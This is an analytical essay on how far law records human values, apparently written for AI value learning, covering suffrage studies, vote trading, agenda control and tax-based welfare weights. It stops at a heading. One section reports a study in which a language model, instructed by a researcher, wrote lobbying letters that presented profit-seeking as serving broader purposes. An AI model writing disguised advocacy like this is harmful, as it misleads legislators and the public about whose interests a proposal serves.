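People who can't vote can still have some influence on the law. Non-citizens can protest, lobby and sue, and voters may care what happens to them. People can also have a legal right to vote that gives them no influence because nobody counts their ballots.

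### What happens when people gain a vote

To find out whether the missing votes matter, economists have looked for cases in which a group gained the vote at different times in different places. Comparing countries with wide and narrow electorates would not show this, because such countries differ in many other ways.

American states gave women the vote one by one from 1869, until the Nineteenth Amendment extended it to the whole country in 1920. Miller (2008), in *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History*, used this timing to test whether child mortality departed from its trend when a state's women gained the vote. It fell by 8–15%, or about 20,000 deaths a year nationwide. Local spending on public health rose suddenly after the suffrage laws and paid for door-to-door campaigns to teach hygiene. Deaths fell only from the infectious childhood diseases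 that better hygiene could prevent, as we would expect if the campaigns were responsible.

*Women's Preferences and Child Survival in American History* (Miller, 2006), an early draft of the study, found no unusual change in child mortality just before the suffrage laws passed. The effects were also similar in states that chose women's suffrage and states that had it imposed on them by the amendment. Both findings make it less likely that the states that gave women the vote were just the ones where children's health was already improving.

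The draft also describes how Congress came to fund a national programme for mothers and infants in 1921, before anyone knew how women would vote. It quotes a historian who attributes this mainly to politicians' "fear of being punished at the polls". This is an example of McAdams's argument in which legislators were responding to votes they feared in future elections.

The Voting Rights Act of 1965 allows a closer comparison because it abolished literacy tests for voter registration, which seven southern states had used and four had not. Officials had applied the tests far more strictly to Black applicants, so learning to read did not help much. Black registration in the seven states rose from 33.8% in 1964 to 56.5% in 1968, while in the other four it rose from 60% to 71.4%.

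Cascio and Washington (2012), in *Valuing the Vote*, a working paper whose final version appeared in 2014, studied what this did to the money that state governments passed to local ones, nearly three-quarters of which was for education. Abolishing the tests should have mattered most in counties with many Black residents. Let H be the growth in state money per person after 1965 in those counties, and L the growth in counties with few Black residents. The effect of abolishing the tests is then

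(H − L) in states with tests − (H − L) in states without tests.

The first subtraction removes the effect of anything that changed a whole state, such as a richer treasury. The second removes the effect of anything that favoured heavily Black counties across the South, such as a general change in racial attitudes. The result would still be biased if something else had favoured those counties only in the states with literacy tests. Cascio and Washington checked for this by allowing for differences in school desegregation, Black political activism and redistricting, and their main findings held.

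The study found that for every ten percentage points of Black population in 1960, a county in a state with literacy tests gained an extra 5% in state money per person over the next decade and a half. The average county in those states gained 12.4%. This was a considerable increase, because states provided nearly 40% of local government revenue in the South.

The South had no Black governors in these years and very few Black state legislators, so white politicians moved the money. George Wallace, who had promised Alabama segregation forever in 1963, was courting Black voters by the early 1970s. County figures cannot rule out that money for a heavily Black county went to its white schools. But Cascio and Washington also found that the share of Black teenagers enrolled in school rose in the same places.

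In Brazil, the people who gained a voice already had the right to vote, and the law required most of them to vote. Until the 1990s, voters had to write a candidate's name or number on a paper ballot with only written instructions, though 23% of adults could not read or write a simple note. Officials discarded a quarter or more of the votes for state legislatures as blank or invalid. New electronic machines had a number pad like a telephone's, showed the candidate's photograph and warned voters who typed a number that matched no candidate.

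In 1998, Brazil had too few electronic voting machines for the whole country, so only municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters got them. Towns just above and just below that line were otherwise alike. Fujiwara (2015), in *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health*, compared them and found that the machines raised the share of valid votes by about 12 percentage points, from 78% to roughly 90%. Turnout did not change. The rise was 14.7 points in the half of these towns with more illiteracy and 9.2 in the other half. Towns on either side of the line showed no such gap in valid votes in 1994, when every town used paper, or in 2002, when every town used the machines.

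State governments run much of the health system that poorer Brazilians rely on, so Fujiwara looked for effects on policy at the state level. In a state with 80% of its voters in towns above the line, that 80% would have switched to machines between the 1994 and 1998 elections, and the other 20% by 2002. In a state with only 30% above the line, 30% would have switched by 1998 and the other 70% by 2002. If the newly valid votes raised health spending, it should have grown faster in the first state after 1998, and then faster in the second after 2002.

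The states did follow this pattern, which few other causes could produce. Fujiwara estimates that bringing in about a tenth of Brazil's voters raised the share of state budgets spent on health by 3.4 percentage points, and health spending by 34% over eight years. The share of uneducated mothers who had more than seven prenatal visits rose by 7 percentage points, and the share of their babies born at low weight fell by half a percentage point. Neither changed in this way for more educated mothers, who tend to use private doctors.

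*Free or fair elections?*, another study of the machines' introduction, points out that they also made it harder to commit fraud while counting votes, although ballot stuffing became relatively more attractive. Some of the new responsiveness may therefore have come from politicians who could no longer rig the count. Whether the cause was a simpler ballot or less fraud makes little difference to an illiterate voter, whose vote had not been counting in either case. The distinction matters more to anyone who wants to predict what a simpler ballot would do in a country with honest counts.

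The three studies are strong evidence that changing who has standing changes policy. They also show that reading the earlier policies as a record of everyone's values would have been a serious mistake. For example, Alabama's school spending in 1960 was not evidence that Black parents cared little about schools.

All three, however, measure spending, which may be the easiest thing for a new group of voters to win. Cascio and Washington note that a politician can pay for roads and schools in several communities at once, but has to take one side when voting on a divisive bill. A minority that gains the vote may therefore get a better school long before it gets a law that the majority dislikes. The children who lived longer because of women's suffrage could not vote themselves. They gained because the new voters cared about them, which people without a vote cannot always count on.

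### An abortion law from 1864

When a group gains the vote, legislators have a reason to change the budget, and they have to pass a new one every year or two. But most statutes stay in force until someone repeals them, so they can long outlast the electorate that produced them.

In 1864 the first legislature of the Arizona Territory, made up of 27 men, adopted a legal code that made it a crime to bring about an abortion except to save the woman's life. The penalty was two to five years in prison. The territory had a few thousand settlers. Its women could not vote until 1912, and its Native American inhabitants could not vote until 1948.

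Courts blocked the ban after 1973, when the US Supreme Court recognised a constitutional right to abortion in *Roe v. Wade*. The Court overturned *Roe* in 2022, and in April 2024 Arizona's supreme court ruled by four votes to two that prosecutors could enforce the old ban. The legislature repealed it within a month. That November, about 62% of voters approved an amendment adding a right to abortion to the state constitution.

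For a few weeks, a model that treated Arizona's statutes as evidence of what Arizonans valued would have inferred that they wanted a near-total ban on abortion, even though the ban reflected the views of a few thousand men who had been dead for a century.

However, later legislatures carried the ban over into new codes. In 2022, legislators passed a separate law that prohibited most abortions after 15 weeks and stated that it did not repeal the older ban. The judges in the majority relied on that statement. The ban was therefore also some evidence of the preferences of the 2022 legislators, who left it in place when they could have removed it. It was very little evidence of the preferences of legislators who sat between 1973 and 2022, since they had no pressing reason to repeal a law that nobody could enforce.

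Nay's suggestion that recent statutes should count for more than old ones needs some care here, because Arizona's ban is 160 years old by its date of enactment but less than 50 by the date of the latest code. Neither date shows when people who could vote last had a real chance to change the law and a reason to do so, which is what matters if the law is to serve as evidence of their preferences. To find that out, a developer would need the statute's history as well as its text.

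### Who should have standing?

The studies show that it matters who has a vote, but they don't show who should have one. Political philosophers call the question of who should have a vote the boundary problem. A democracy cannot solve it simply by voting, because it would first have to decide who could take part in that vote.

One answer is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The political theorist Robert Goodin gave the principle its most demanding form in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007). Suppose a town is voting on whether to build a dam that would flood a village across the border. The decision affects the villagers only if the town builds the dam, so whether they are entitled to vote would depend on the result of the vote. To avoid this circularity, Goodin includes everyone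 whom the decision could possibly affect. But a legislature could put almost anything on its agenda, including a gift to a distant country or a war against it, so under his version nearly everyone should have a say in nearly every decision.

Goodin accepts this conclusion, writing in *Democratically Binding* (2011) that in an ideal world there would be no limit on who may vote, although there should be limits on what they may vote about. Critics take the same conclusion as a reason to reject the principle. A global electorate could outvote Icelanders on Icelandic fishing, although Icelanders have far more at stake. Giving people votes in proportion to their stakes would help, but whoever measured the stakes would largely decide the outcome.

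The main alternative is to give standing only to members of a political community. Members have to obey the laws they make, pay for them and go on living with one another. A group that loses one vote has a reason to accept the result because it can hope to win the next. This works only if much the same people vote each time. A small country also has little self-government if its neighbours can outvote it.

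Deciding who the members are is difficult. If the law defines membership, a government can make its laws look more representative by excluding the people who dislike them, as southern US states did to Black citizens starting in the 1890s. Many theorists therefore give a say to everyone who is subject to the law. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) look for the most credible account of what being subject to a law means, and argue that even this account has problems.

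| Group | Citizens only | Everyone subject to the law | Everyone affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children who are citizens | Yes, though without a vote | Yes | Yes |
| Resident non-citizens | No | Yes | Yes |
| Citizens with convictions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Foreigners abroad | No | Rarely | Often |
| Future people | Not yet | If the law lasts | Disputed |

Current practice conflicts with all three principles in places. For example, no principle in the table excludes citizens with convictions, so a state that denies them a vote needs another argument, such as that they have forfeited the right to vote.

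The entry for future people is disputed because the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö argues, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, that we cannot affect people who live several generations from now, so the principle does not require us to include them. Philosophers have a well-known reason for claims like this. A large change in policy alters who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations different people are born. Someone born in 2200 into a damaged climate could not complain that a better policy in 2026 would have left them better off, because under that policy they would never have existed. Even if this is right, it shows only that the all-affected principle is poorly suited to questions about the distant future. It is still worse to leave behind a world in which people live badly than one in which they live well, and we can learn little about how much worse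 from laws written by the living.

### When an AI acts across a border

Suppose an American retailer uses an AI system to choose its suppliers, and the system has learned its values from American law. That law covers wages and fire exits in Ohio in detail but contains very little about factories in Bangladesh. If the system treats the law as a full record of what matters, it will protect workers in Ohio but buy from the cheapest factory in Bangladesh, however that factory treats its workers.

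Under the all-affected principle, the factory workers' preferences count because the system's choices affect them. They had no part in making American law, so the developer made a mistake before training began by choosing that law as the only source of preferences. The developer would have to learn the workers' preferences from another source. For a chatbot with users all over the world, this would mean learning the preferences of nearly everyone.

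The membership view is about who should make a community's laws, so it does not permit the system to ignore the workers. Someone can believe that only Americans should elect Congress and also believe that an American company does wrong when it buys from a factory with locked fire exits. The law's silence also does not show that Americans are indifferent. US courts presume that a federal statute applies only inside the country unless Congress indicates otherwise, so the silence often reflects Congress's focus on domestic matters and not a judgement about foreigners.

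Counting someone's interests is also much easier than giving them a vote. A system can take account of a worker in Dhaka, while a worldwide election on every decision is impossible. But the developer then decides what the worker wants and how much it matters, and the worker cannot object. American children were in a similar position when women gained the vote, but their mothers knew them and had much stronger reasons to care about them than a software company has to care about factory workers it will never meet.

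One remedy is for the system to follow the law of the place where its actions take effect, an option Kolt and colleagues include in their survey. Bangladeshi workers can vote for the parliament that writes Bangladesh's labour law, so this would give them some of the standing they lack under American law. It would not help young children or future people, who cannot vote in any country.

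## What does lawmaking do to the preferences it combines?

Even if everyone could vote and every legislator represented their constituents perfectly, the law would still not be a record of what most people want. Legislators trade votes, someone decides which proposals they vote on, and many bills need far more than half the votes to pass. Reading a law as the majority's view will therefore lead to different mistakes depending on how the law was made.

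### Vote trading

Suppose a country has three equal groups, A, B and C, each with one vote in the legislature. Project X is a harbour for A, project Y is a railway for B, and everyone shares the costs. The table shows how much each group would gain or lose.

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project X | +6 | −4 | −4 | −2 |
| Project Y | −4 | +6 | −4 | −2 |
| Both | +2 | +2 | −8 | −4 |

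Voted on separately, each project fails by two votes to one. If A and B put both into one bill, they each gain 2 and the bill passes, although two-thirds of the country opposes each project and the country as a whole loses 4. A reader who took the law as the majority's view would wrongly conclude that the harbour and the railway each had majority support. The law shows only that a majority preferred having both projects to having neither.

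Legislators can trade votes, or logroll, without a joint bill. *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (Casella and Macé, 2020) distinguishes bundling from explicit trades, in which A might vote for the railway today and B for the harbour next week. Explicit trades are harder to detect afterwards because they leave two separate laws, each with its own recorded majority.

Vote trading can also stop laws that a majority wants. Riker and Brams (1973), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, imagined three legislators and six bills, each with two supporters and one opponent. Every legislator strongly dislikes two of the bills (−4 each) and mildly likes the other four (+2 or +3 each). Without trades, all six pass and each legislator gains 2 overall. Suppose two legislators agree that each will vote against a bill the other dislikes. Each gives up a bill worth 2 and escapes one worth −4, so both gain 2,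 but the third legislator loses two bills worth 3 each. If all three pairs trade this way, every bill fails and everyone gets 0. A reader who found none of the six in the statute book might conclude that most legislators opposed them, although two out of three favoured each one.

According to Casella and Macé, vote trading is well documented in the US Congress, but rigorous data are hard to collect, so it is difficult to estimate how much law depends on it. FEE, an American free-market think tank, describes a study that found trades between connected legislators but no clear effect on which bills passed. If that is true in general, trading distorts legislators' voting records more than it distorts the law.

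A referendum on a single question should be better evidence of what voters want. *Simple Majority Voting*, a chapter of Buchanan and Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), explains why voters are unlikely to trade votes in one. They don't know when another issue will come up, each controls too few votes to be worth bargaining with, and the secret ballot prevents anyone from checking whether they kept a promise. Arizona's 2024 vote on abortion is therefore better evidence of what Arizonans wanted than a clause in a long budget bill.

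### Agenda control

Even a referendum's result depends on who writes the question. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied votes in which an official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If voters reject it, spending goes to a level that the law sets in advance, which Romer and Rosenthal call the status quo.

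Say the median voter, the one in the middle, wants a budget of 40 and the proposer wants 100. If the status quo is 0, the median voter prefers anything below 80 to nothing, assuming that a budget 40 too high is as bad as one 40 too low. The proposer can therefore get almost 80, twice what the median voter wants. If the status quo is 20, the limit is 60. In general, when the status quo *q* is below the median voter's ideal *m*, the limit is 2*m* − *q*.

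The same voters will accept a bigger budget when the alternative is worse. Romer and Rosenthal apply this to a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more the department can persuade voters to spend on a new one, even if they would all have preferred something cheaper.

A town that spends 80 on schools may care no more about education than one that spends 60, because the towns may differ only in what happens after a "no" vote. Comparing jurisdictions is often a better guide to opinion than reading one statute, but here it misleads unless the reader also knows the status quo in each place. If a "no" vote would leave spending at 0 in the first town and 20 in the second, the midpoint between the status quo and actual spending is 40 in both, which implies that voters in the two towns prefer the same amount. This calculation is valid only if the proposer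 in each town proposed the most that voters would accept.

School budget votes in Oregon offer a test of the theory. Many districts had a status quo at or near zero, because state law tied the amount they could raise without a vote to their spending in 1916. From 1987, a district whose budget failed could keep at least the previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this change sharply limited the districts' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with something worse. In a study of 544 New York school districts, Romer, Rosenthal and Munley found that large districts behaved more like the proposer in the model, while small ones proposed budgets closer to what the median voter wanted. Rosenthal (2012) concedes in *The Setter Model* that the theory puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. For instance, it allows only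 one vote and assumes that the proposer knows how everyone will respond.

*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) shows that voting many times and being able to look ahead often doesn't protect legislators. In a version of the paper's example, three legislators rank four possible laws, K, L, M and N.

| | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
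| Legislator 1 | N | K | L | M |
| Legislator 2 | L | M | N | K |
| Legislator 3 | M | N | K | L |

The current law is N. A committee chair, who has no vote, likes K best, then L, then M, then N. There is time for three votes, and only the chair can make proposals. The chair proposes M, then L, then K, and all three pass, although every legislator prefers N to K.

The legislators are voting sensibly. At the last vote the law is L, and legislators 1 and 3 prefer K. If the legislators had rejected L at the second vote, the chair would have proposed it again at the third and won. If they had rejected M at the first, the two remaining votes would have let the chair move the law only from N to M and then to L. So every vote is really a choice between K and L, and a majority prefers K. None of the legislators prefers K to N, but a reader who knew only that K had replaced N would infer that most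 of them did.

According to Ali and colleagues, a chair with enough rounds of bargaining can always pass their favourite law if, for every other law, there is an alternative that both the chair and a majority prefer. Such alternatives almost always exist when a bill covers three or more separate issues, or when it can include payments to particular groups. That gives chairs a reason to bundle issues. Chairs have much less power when bargaining can go on indefinitely, so they also benefit from deadlines.

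Casella and Macé describe a way of bundling, due to Câmara and Eguia, that makes everyone worse off. Each of three projects gives a different voter 3 points and takes 2 points from each of the other two, so each project would fail alone. The agenda setter splits every project in half and writes three bills, each combining halves of two different projects. Each bill gives two voters half a point and takes 2 points from the third, so all three bills pass. The country gets all three projects, and every voter loses a point overall.

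### Vetoes, unequal votes and old laws

In *Pivotal Politics* (1998), the political scientist Keith Krehbiel explained gridlock in Congress by identifying the legislators whose votes a bill needs to pass. Suppose each of the 100 US senators wants a tax set at a different level, from 1 to 100. The tax is now 65, so 64 senators want it lower. That is more than the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster, the tactic of prolonging debate to prevent a vote. But if the president vetoes the cut, they need 67 votes to override the veto, so the tax stays at 65. A reader who assumed that legislators keep the laws they like would wrongly conclude that the majority wanted the tax at 65, when a minority kept it there.

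In a country with many vetoes, new laws are better evidence of support. A bill that had to win 60 or 67 votes must have had broad support in the chamber, at least as a package. But the absence of a law becomes much weaker evidence of opposition, and such absences are common. Two-thirds of the proposals in Gilens's data failed.

Support in a chamber can also differ from support in the country. California had about 39.5 million residents in the 2020 census and Wyoming had 577,000, but each has two senators, so a Wyoming resident has about 68 times as much weight in the Senate. The 21 least populous states have about 11% of the fifty states' population but 42 senators, enough to sustain a filibuster, though they rarely vote as a bloc because they include Vermont as well as Wyoming. Equal districts would only partly solve this mismatch between seats and votes, because a party that wins 51% of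 the vote in 51 of 101 equal districts and nothing elsewhere controls the legislature with about 26% of the vote.

A law's effect can also change while its text stays the same, which the political scientist Jacob Hacker calls drift. The US federal minimum wage reached $7.25 an hour in July 2009 and was still $7.25 fifteen years later, after prices had risen by about 46%. It had lost almost a third of its purchasing power, although Congress had never voted to cut it. A model that treated $7.25 as the public's current view of fair pay would count the effect of inflation as a decision. People who like how a law is drifting only need to block revisions, and vetoes help them do so.

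One remedy is a sunset clause, which makes a law expire unless the legislature renews it. Renewal would at least show that a recent majority preferred the law to having none. But Romer and Rosenthal warn that letting a programme's funding fall to zero by default can strengthen the agency that proposes its budget. The renewed law could therefore be further from what the majority wants than the old one was.

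### Small groups with large stakes

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups often fail to organise, because each member benefits from the group's success whether or not they contributed. A tariff might cost 10 million households $20 a year each and give ten manufacturers $15 million each. The households would lose $200 million and the manufacturers would gain $150 million. No household would spend a week lobbying to save $20, but each manufacturer could spend $1 million on lobbyists and still gain $14 million. Legislators would therefore hear mainly from the manufacturers and pass the tariff.

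Most households have never heard of the tariff, though a reader might infer from it that the public values domestic industry enough to pay for it. McAdams's argument is little help here because, although legislators fear voters who might punish them, people who don't know about a law will not vote against anyone for passing it.

This advantage doesn't depend on being rich. Taxi drivers who want the city to limit the number of taxis have it over their passengers. The advantage can also work through control of the agenda. Romer and Rosenthal suggest that running for a school board takes so much time and money that mainly people with a strong interest in schools do it. Ali and colleagues cite evidence that interest groups give more campaign money to legislators with power over procedure. Lupia (1992) examined when ballot measures serve the majority and when they serve a well-organised minority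 that controls the agenda. The voters in his model know the status quo better than the proposal and are unsure what the proposal's backers want.

Large groups do sometimes win when politicians expect them to vote on an issue, as with the hygiene campaigns that followed women's suffrage. Olson's theory is therefore most useful for the parts of the law that few voters follow, including most regulations.

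### Whose reasons does a law give?

Legislators who disagree can sometimes pass a law by choosing words that each side reads differently. If half of them want factories to cut emissions by 10% and half want a cut of 50%, both halves may vote for a "reasonable" cut and leave an agency or a court to decide what that means. No legislator wants a moderate cut of perhaps 30%, but a reader might infer from the word that people do. If a court later settles on 20%, it adds the judges' view to the legal record.

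Manning points out in *Inside Congress's Mind* (2015) that otherwise opposed schools of legal interpretation accept that a large body like Congress has no subjective intention on the hard questions that usually reach the courts. Judges often fill the gap with a presumption. Postell's *Does the Major Questions Doctrine Get Congress Right?* discusses one championed by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, which is that Congress does not mean to hide in a statute the power to decide major questions. A ruling based on this presumption relies on a generalisation about how Congress behaves, which may be wrong about the particular law.

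The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle argued in 1992 that Congress is "a 'They,' not an 'It'", so it has no single intent. Doerfler (2017), in *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?*, identifies two arguments in this tradition. The first is that a law may reflect the choices of whoever set the agenda, particularly when majority preferences form a cycle, as they do for K, L, M and N. The second is that legislators can support the same policy for different reasons. In Doerfler's example, one legislator backs a policy because she thinks it will work, and another because she thinks it will not work very well but will make a good fig leaf.

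The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have studied what happens when a group votes on reasons as well as conclusions. Suppose three legislators are considering a ban on a pesticide, and each would support the ban if the pesticide harms children or pollutes rivers.

| | It harms children | It pollutes rivers | Ban it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislator 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Legislator 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
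| Legislator 3 | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

The ban passes by two votes to one. If the statute opens by declaring that the pesticide harms children and pollutes rivers, it gives two reasons for the ban, and a majority rejects each of them.

List and Pettit call this kind of conflict the discursive dilemma. Their standard example is a court of three judges who must find a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge accepts both points, another accepts only that the contract was valid, and the third accepts only that the defendant broke it. A majority accepts each point, but two of the three judges would find the defendant not liable. A court that voted on each point would therefore reach the opposite result from one that voted on liability. List and Pettit proved that no procedure, majority voting or otherwise, can guarantee consistent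 judgements for every combination of individual views if it treats all members equally and settles each question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question.

This is a particular problem for learning values from law, because a value is the reason behind a preference. Although the pesticide ban matches the majority's preference perfectly, a model would be wrong to infer from the law's opening lines that most legislators were worried about children.

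### Can a legislature have an intention?

Doerfler collects several replies from Shepsle's critics. Farber and Frickey point out that real legislatures are much more stable than the theory of voting cycles predicts. Justice Stephen Breyer notes that people readily attribute intentions to companies and armies. The linguist Timothy Grinsell adds that a single person who weighs several criteria can also have cyclic preferences, and nobody concludes that such a person has no intentions. In *Misreading Law, Misreading Democracy*, Victoria Nourse dismisses the denial of collective intent as "cheap intent skepticism", because groups like Congress do make decisions and readers can look for their meaning.

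Doerfler thinks both sides are wrong to focus on adding up individual attitudes. A company can intend to settle a lawsuit that most of its employees have never heard of, because the employees have accepted that its lawyers make such decisions. Members of Congress have not delegated the meaning of a bill to its sponsors in this way. He concludes that legislative intent is a fiction that readers need, so they should interpret a statute as if it had a single author. For example, the War Powers Resolution limits how long a president can use the armed forces in hostilities unless Congress "has declared war". Everyone understands that the 1941 declaration against Japan does not count, because they know the resolution's purpose.

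An AI could use the same fiction to work out what a statute requires, so these difficulties are less serious when law is used as a constraint. But an imaginary author's intentions are not evidence of what the public values. Bell offers a different reason to take a legislature's explanations seriously: the legislature gave them publicly and owes people an explanation, whatever its members privately wanted. This supports treating the stated reasons as part of a settlement, even when no majority believes them.

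### What majority votes miss

Vote trading can also reflect how much people care, which a simple majority vote cannot. Suppose the harbour were worth 10 to A and the railway 10 to B, with the same costs of 4 to everyone else. Each project would now benefit the country by 2, but would still fail by two votes to one if voted on separately. As a bundle they pass, and the country gains 4. A poll that only counted supporters and opponents would have shown that both projects were unpopular, but not how much they mattered to the people who wanted them.

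The votes are the same whether the deal helps or harms the country. If each project is worth *g* to the group that wants it, A and B gain from the bundle whenever *g* is above 4, but the country gains only when *g* is above 8. Between 4 and 8, the bundle passes and harms the country. A reader of the votes can infer that A and B cared about their projects, but not that they cared enough to justify C's loss. Casella and Macé conclude that vote trading improves welfare only under strong assumptions. They find more promise in systems that let each voter spread a fixed number of votes across several decisions.

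Vetoes can protect people from a majority. If closing a minority's schools would save 60 people $100 each and cost 40 people $500 each, a majority vote would close them, but a two-thirds rule would not. At the extreme, a unanimity rule gives everyone a veto. American Affairs presents the argument that a unanimous decision would be fair, since anyone it treated unfairly would withhold consent, but acknowledges that a large society could hardly ever reach one.

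However, a veto protects whoever prefers the status quo, which can include the people doing the harm. Southern senators used the filibuster for decades to block civil rights bills, including bills against lynching. A law that survives because of a veto may therefore protect a vulnerable minority or a powerful one. To distinguish the two cases, a model would need information about whom the law affects and who blocked its repeal, which the statute doesn't contain.

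### AI systems that lobby and draft

All these procedures start from what people want, however much they distort it. That may change if AI systems start to influence the law. Nay (2023), in *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, gave an OpenAI model summaries of congressional bills and companies' descriptions of their own business. The model judged whether each bill was relevant to the company and, if it was, wrote a letter to the bill's sponsor proposing changes. It judged relevance correctly in 75.1% of 485 cases, slightly better than the 70.9% that always answering "no" would have scored. The model's immediate predecessor had scored only 52.2%, however, and OpenAI has long since replaced both.

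The letters are more revealing than the scores. One was written for a drug company about a bill to make Medicare negotiate drug prices. The model's first letter supported the bill and asked for extra incentives for drug companies to negotiate, which Nay did not think was an appropriate change for this company to seek. He then told the model to seek changes that would raise the company's profits and to present them as serving broader purposes. The new letter asked that negotiators consider the cost of research, manufacturing and marketing, so that prices would be "fair and reasonable". If Congress had adopted this wording, a later model could have learned about fairness from a sentence written to protect profits. Human lobbyists do the same thing, but a model could do it for every company and every bill at almost no cost.

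Nay also sees a possible benefit in cheap lobbying, which could help charities and individual citizens more than it helps companies that can already afford to lobby. In Olson's terms, a household might object to a $20 tariff if objecting took a few seconds. But legislators have treated letters as a sign of concern partly because writing one takes effort, and they would learn less about public opinion from letters that took none.

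AI can also write laws. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance about stolen water meters. The councillor who proposed it told his colleagues only afterwards that ChatGPT had drafted it. They may well have agreed with every word, but the AI's text is now part of the legal record that later models can learn from.

Nay's main worry is that law would then become circular as a source of human values. He thinks this could happen as a slow drift, without any system having goals of its own. A simple model shows how the drift could build up. Let *v* be the policy the public wants, and let each new law be a mixture of *v*, with weight 1 − *a*, and an AI's draft, with weight *a*. The AI learns from the previous law, but its drafts always lean by an amount *b* in one direction. Over time, the law settles at

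*v* + *ab* / (1 − *a*).

If *b* is 2 and the drafts have half the weight, the law ends up 2 points from what the public wants. If they have nine-tenths of the weight, it ends up 18 points away, although each draft is only 2 points from the law before it. Giving the drafts more weight also makes the law slower to follow public opinion. When opinion moves by 10 points, the next law moves by 5 in the first case and by 1 in the second. Legislators who noticed the drift could correct it, but they would need information about public opinion that the same systems had not shaped.

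Nay believes that AI should not make law, but he leaves open at what point a helpful tool becomes a key input and how lobbying disclosure rules should change. Disclosure would help developers as well as voters. If lobbyists and legislators had to record which passages came from a model, a developer could leave those passages out of the next model's training data.

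## Can the weight that policy gives each group be worked out from the policy?

A vote in a legislature shows which side won, but not how much the winners valued the losers' interests. Tax and benefit laws look more informative, because they move measurable sums from some people to others. To infer values from these laws, economists assume that a tax system is the best one by some standard, then solve for that standard as a set of welfare weights. A group's welfare weight is the value of an extra dollar for that group, as implied by the policy, relative to a dollar spread evenly over the whole population.

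In the ordinary theory of taxation, an economist picks the weight for each group, estimates how people respond to taxes and calculates the best tax system. The inverse-optimum method runs this calculation backwards, from the tax system to the weights. It is the most precise version yet of the idea that a policy contains a record of values, so it is a good way to see what such a record can and cannot show.

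### The weight on top earners

Suppose a country taxes income above $400,000 at 50%, and the people who earn more than that make $1.2 million on average. Legislators are considering a rate of 51%. If nobody changed their behaviour, the average top earner would pay an extra 1% of the $800,000 they earn above $400,000, or $8,000.

But some top earners will work less, retire sooner or hire better accountants, so the income they report will fall. Economists measure this with an elasticity, *e*, which is the percentage fall in reported income when the share people keep of each extra dollar falls by 1%. Here they keep 49 cents instead of 50, a fall of 2%. If *e* is 0.25, reported income falls by 0.5%, or $6,000, and the government loses $3,000 in tax. The top earner is $8,000 worse off, and the government has $5,000 more to spend on everyone.

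If 50% is the best rate by the legislators' own standard, they must be indifferent to this small change, because they would already have made it if they thought it an improvement. So they must value $8,000 in a top earner's hands the same as $5,000 spread over the population, which gives a top earner's dollar a weight of 5/8, or 0.625.

To put this in symbols, let *t* be the top rate, *k* the line where it starts, *z* the average income of the people above it and *g* their welfare weight. For each small unit of increase in the rate, a top earner loses *z* − *k*, and the government loses *z* · *e* · *t*/(1 − *t*) through the fall in reported income. Indifference requires

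*g*(*z* − *k*) = (*z* − *k*) − *z* · *e* · *t*/(1 − *t*).

Dividing by *z* − *k*, and writing *a* for *z*/(*z* − *k*), gives

*g* = 1 − *a* · *e* · *t*/(1 − *t*).

The number *a* describes how thin the top of the income distribution is. It is 1.5 in the example and would be higher if there were fewer incomes far above the line. The next table keeps the law and the incomes fixed and changes only *e*.

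| Elasticity *e* | Fall in reported income | Tax lost | Net revenue from the $8,000 | Weight *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $6,000 | $3,000 | $5,000 | 0.625 |
| 0.5 | $12,000 | $6,000 | $2,000 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | $19,200 | $9,600 | −$1,600 | −0.2 |

So the same tax law could come from legislators who care about top earners nearly two-thirds as much as about the average person, or from legislators who care a quarter as much. In the last row, where *e* is 0.8, the rate is so high that cutting it would raise more revenue. Legislators who understood this and kept the rate anyway would have to want top earners to be poorer for its own sake.

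A model that learned from statutes alone would have only one of the three numbers it needs, because only *t* appears in the tax code. A researcher can estimate *a* from tax records. It is about 1.5 in the United States and about 3.2 in the Netherlands, so a 50% rate and an *e* of 0.25 would imply a weight of 0.625 in the United States but 0.21 in the Netherlands. The elasticity, *e*, is harder to determine because economists disagree about it, and because inferring the legislators' values requires the figure they themselves believed when they set the rate.

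### French taxes and health insurance

The economists François Bourguignon and Amedeo Spadaro were the first to apply the method to income tax. In *Tax-Benefit Revealed Social Preferences* (2005), they used a 1995 survey of French households and a computer model of the country's tax and benefit rules to calculate how much of an extra euro the state would take from single workers at each level of hourly pay. They then solved for the weights twice, with elasticities of 0.1 and 0.5, roughly the ends of the range found in studies of French workers.

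When Bourguignon and Spadaro counted income taxes and means-tested benefits, the weights were positive almost everywhere and fell as pay rose, much as an economist would expect. They then added contributions to health insurance, which workers pay in proportion to their earnings although everyone gets roughly the same cover. This raised the state's share of an extra euro of earnings by about 15 percentage points. The weights were still sensible with the low elasticity, which assumes that people respond little to tax, but with the high one they turned negative for about the richest 5%. Bourguignon and Spadaro concluded that the French authorities either gave the rich a negative weight or believed that people respond little to tax. The published version, *Tax-benefit revealed social preferences* (2012), concludes more cautiously that the authorities "may appear" to give the rich a negative weight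 under some plausible elasticities.

They also proved more generally that, if the tax schedule and the distribution of pay have no infinitely sharp jumps, there is always an elasticity low enough to make every weight positive. So almost any tax system could have been chosen by people who gave everyone's welfare positive weight, if we assume they thought people respond little to taxes.

The health contributions raise a different kind of problem, because before starting the calculation the economist has to decide whether compulsory insurance payments count as redistribution. That decision depends on what the law is for, and it affects whether the French state seems to disfavor its richest citizens.

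### Four Dutch parties

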